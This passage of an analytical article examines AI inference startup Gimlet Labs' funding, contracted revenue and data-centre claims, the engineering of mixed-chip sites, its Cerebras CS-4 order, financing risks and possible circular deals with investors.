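The second row is more plausible, since Series A investors commonly buy around a fifth of a company. But databases usually list valuations with the new money included, which favours the first. The figure could also come from an earlier sale of shares. It is unlikely to be the seed round's valuation, because the $12 million would then have bought only 6% of a company that had not yet launched. Without the share documents, it is safer to say that the Series A investors gained "at least tenfold" than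 "sixteenfold", and even that assumes the announced price applied to the whole round.

### Contracts, plans and working machines

Asgar and colleagues wrote that since March Gimlet had added "billions in contracted revenue" and "gigawatts of datacenter pipeline", and was "quickly scaling to hundreds of megawatts in managed capacity". None of these claims gives a figure for sales made or machines running.

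Contracted revenue is money that customers have agreed to pay for future service. A supplier can record it as revenue only as it provides the service, which may take years. For example, Compute Forecast's *Boost Run Lands $525.6 Million Cohere AI Cloud Deal* describes a five-year contract, averaging $105 million a year, between a cloud company and the AI developer Cohere. If Gimlet's "billions" means $2 billion over five years, that averages $400 million a year. The $3 billion valuation is 7.5 times that amount, a much lower multiple than the one based on past revenue. But Gimlet can earn the money only if it gets the capacity running on time and its customers can still pay.

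A data-centre pipeline is even less certain. The term has no fixed meaning, and companies may include sites they have leased, are negotiating for or are only considering. Two gigawatts would be a ninth of the power that all AI data centres used in 2025, by Gimlet's own figure, so Gimlet can't have had anything close to that in operation. It left the pipeline out of its press release.

*AI data centers delays push inference chips into existing sites* (Anthony, 2026) reported in November that new AI data centres were taking so long to build that SambaNova was selling air-cooled racks for existing telecoms sites and colocation sites, where companies rent space for their own machines.

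The several hundred megawatts Gimlet is "scaling to" are also capacity it plans to add, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gimlet Labs nabs $300M for its disaggregated inference platform* (2026). Channel Insider noted that Gimlet did not disclose how much of its pipeline was under development or how much of the contracted revenue it had recognized. The publication advised companies that might resell or install the service to check how much capacity was live.

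### A cloud company or a software company?

Gimlet sells its technology through its own cloud and as managed software at customers' sites, and the cloud business needs much more money. Gimlet has to buy or rent the chips, power and space for its cloud, and it loses money when they sit idle, but it can charge for every token. At a customer's site, the customer pays for the hardware and takes the risk of idle chips, while Gimlet charges only for its software and services. Gimlet mostly needs engineers to expand the managed software business.

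Gimlet's press release attributed the billions in contracted revenue to Gimlet Cloud, which suggests the money comes from the side of its business that needs more capital. That is slightly puzzling, because Asgar had told Cerebral Valley in the spring that frontier labs and neoclouds preferred to host the software themselves. He expected young AI companies to use Gimlet's cloud, and they would have had to sign very large contracts to reach billions in under six months. A lab may have changed its mind, or Gimlet may use the name "Gimlet Cloud" for both the version it hosts and the one customers host. "Managed capacity" is also ambiguous, since it could include machines that customers own.

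Gimlet started with software and expanded into data centres because its customers needed help with them. Asgar told Bloomberg that most customers didn't know how to set up a data centre for several kinds of chip, Z Potentials reported. Gimlet now helps customers build their data centres and is building its own.

### What a mixed-chip site needs

Operators normally fill a data centre with identical racks, so that one design for power, water and cables works everywhere. Mixing different kinds of rack complicates all three.

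NVIDIA's and Cerebras' systems need cooling water at different temperatures, so an operator can either build two water loops, each with its own pumps and heat exchangers, or run one loop cold enough for both. Two loops cost more to build, and SemiAnalysis ranks cooling as a data centre's second-largest capital expense, after electrical systems, excluding the computing equipment. A single loop can waste electricity by chilling some of the water more than necessary.

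The usual measure of this waste is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total power a site uses divided by the power that reaches its computing equipment. At a site with a 100-megawatt supply and a PUE of 1.2, about 83 megawatts reach the computers. If colder water raises the PUE to 1.3, only about 77 do. The loss of roughly 6 megawatts for computing offsets some of the efficiency that mixing chips was supposed to provide.

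Power is harder to plan because demand shifts between the prefill and decode chips as traffic changes. On a 100-megawatt site, each group might need up to 60 megawatts, so the operator has to install 120 megawatts of wiring and cooling and keep the two groups from peaking together. The racks can also be so dense that a hall built for ordinary air-cooled servers would need major changes to take them. Cerebras' newest system, for example, puts three wafer-sized processors in one rack and doubles the power delivered to each, according to Futurum's *Cerebras CS-4 Makes the Rack the New Chip*.

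The network has to join machines that normally use their makers' own connections. NVIDIA links the GPUs within a rack through its proprietary NVLink, while Cerebras' new system uses an Ethernet-based network. AMD's *Data Center Design Guide* advises planning for total bandwidth of hundreds of terabits a second in large AI installations. At 100 terabits a second, a network could move at most 320 of the 39 GB KV caches from the earlier coding-agent example each second. That is plenty for a small site, but a large one with thousands of agents could need more, particularly if it moves whole caches back and forth rather than just the new parts.

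SiliconANGLE reported that Gimlet is also developing an inference server that has no motherboard and can run outside data centres. If the server works, Gimlet could depend less on new data centres, but designing servers is another large expense for a young company.

### The Cerebras order

Gimlet's most concrete expansion plan came on 28 September, when Cerebras agreed to supply it with systems that can draw roughly 100 megawatts. Cherney reported that Cerebras would deliver them over one to two years. Gimlet will operate and maintain the systems and expects to offer them in its cloud in 2027. The companies did not disclose the price.

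The order is for the CS-4, the three-wafer system Cerebras unveiled over the summer. Cerebras disclosed no prices or customer agreements at the launch, according to The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system*. Gimlet has since become a launch partner, but Cerebras had already announced a partnership on mixed-chip inference with Gimlet's London rival Callosum in August (Cerebras, 2026).

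The 100 megawatts appear to cover only the Cerebras machines. Gimlet plans to combine them with GPUs, so the full system would need more power.

Asgar told Reuters that Gimlet would sell this capacity mainly to companies and startups that build their whole products around AI, for uses such as cybersecurity, voice and financial analysis. These customers differ from the frontier lab and hyperscaler that Gimlet emphasized in March, although Gimlet still plans to run frontier models on the hardware. Filling the capacity with them will also be harder, because Gimlet might need dozens of startups to use the 100 megawatts that a single lab could fill.

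Lagonsin reported that the companies are aiming for up to 3,000 tokens a second, which looks achievable for at least some models. SemiAnalysis expects the CS-4 to reach nearly 4,000 tokens a second per user on frontier models, twice its figure for the CS-3, while a Blackwell GPU system serving a reasonable number of users reaches about 100. But Cerebras' measured speed on Kimi K2.6 was 981 tokens a second, only half of SemiAnalysis's figure for the CS-3. If the CS-4 doubles that speed too, it will reach just under 2,000, and Gimlet would need its own software or speculative decoding to get to 3,000 on a model of that size.

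### What the money buys

Gimlet's 2025 cost study gives a rough idea of what this capacity costs. It lists a B200 at $40,000, and the chip draws about 1,000 watts. If half of a site's power reaches the GPUs, each megawatt supports 500 of them, which cost $20 million. If the infrastructure costs as much as the chips, as in Kim and colleagues' main example, the total is about $40 million a megawatt.

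| Money or capacity | Equivalent at $40 million a megawatt |
|---|---|
| Series A, $80 million | 2 megawatts |
| Series B, $300 million | 7.5 megawatts |
| 100 megawatts | $4 billion |
| 300 megawatts | $12 billion |
| 1 gigawatt | $40 billion |

These prices are from mid-2025 and apply to GPUs, so the Cerebras order could cost much more or less than $4 billion. Even at half the price, the whole Series B would pay for only 15 megawatts. Gimlet said it would use the money to build out its cloud operations and expand its team, and did not promise to buy all the hardware with it.

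Gimlet could borrow a good deal against its customer contracts, but $2 billion of contracts would not by themselves finance even 100 megawatts of its own hardware, let alone several hundred. Suppose the contracts pay $400 million a year for five years and a lender charges 8% interest, the rate in Gimlet's cost study. If all of that revenue went to the lender, it could repay a loan of about $1.6 billion, enough for 40 megawatts. Paying for electricity and staff would reduce that amount. Unless "billions" means considerably more than two, someone else will have to own much of the hardware.

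### Who pays for the rest?

In the simplest case, customers buy the machines and hire Gimlet to run them. Gimlet can also rent space and chips from other operators, which Asgar said in the spring it was already doing. Renting avoids the upfront cost, but Gimlet has to make regular payments even if it doesn't have enough customers.

Chipmakers sometimes help too, by leasing equipment or accepting payment over time. Cerebras will deliver its systems in stages, which could let Gimlet pay for later machines with revenue from earlier ones. The terms are undisclosed, so it is impossible to tell how the two companies divided the risk. Raghuram and colleagues write that NVIDIA is working with financial partners to raise more than $500 billion for AI data centres, but they don't say that Gimlet will receive any of it.

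Debt would make Gimlet's growth much riskier. The first year's interest on a $4 billion loan at 8% would be $320 million, more than the Series B. If Gimlet had already borrowed the money and bought the chips, a year's delay in opening a site could ruin the company.

The market may also have turned since the round. In September, Raghuram and colleagues wrote that companies were leasing GPUs at record prices. By early December, The Information was reporting unsold NVIDIA servers and falling rental rates. Cheaper GPUs would lower Gimlet's costs if it rents them, but would also give its customers cheaper alternatives and reduce the value of any hardware it has bought. Long contracts protect Gimlet from this until they expire, provided the customers can pay.

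Some of the largest buyers of AI computing are spending far more than they earn. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported that OpenAI expected to burn another $40 billion in 2027. Gimlet has never named OpenAI as a customer, but a lender relying on any lab's contract would ask where the lab will get the money to pay in year four.

### Investors who are also suppliers

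Several of the new investors have their own interest in AI hardware, including the processor designer Arm, Microsoft's venture fund M12, and Samsung Ventures, whose parent group makes chips and memory. The trading firms Hudson River Trading and XTX Markets also invested. Gimlet has customers in financial services but hasn't disclosed whether these two are among them.

These investors can be more useful than ordinary ones. A chipmaker can give Gimlet early hardware and engineers who know how to write fast kernels for it. In return, the chipmaker gets software that makes its chips easier to adopt. A cloud company can test the software at a scale no startup could afford.

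The worry is about circular deals, in which a supplier invests in a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. If a chipmaker invests $50 million in a startup and the startup buys $50 million of its chips, the chipmaker reports new sales and the startup reports new capacity, though no outside customer has paid for anything. The investment only speeds up a purchase that would have happened anyway if demand is real, but otherwise both companies look healthier than they are and get into trouble at the same time.

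There is little sign of circular financing in Gimlet's round. Cerebras, its largest announced hardware supplier, isn't on the published list of investors, and neither are NVIDIA and AMD. The $300 million round is also small compared with the cost of the planned hardware, so any significant circular financing would have to come through loans, leases or discounts, which Gimlet doesn't have to announce.

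Gimlet's neutrality is a more immediate concern. A customer might wonder whether a chipmaker that owns shares in Gimlet gets special treatment when the software assigns work. It is harder to favour any one hardware company when several competitors are involved. Customers can also check by asking Gimlet to run the same workload on different chips and comparing speed and cost.
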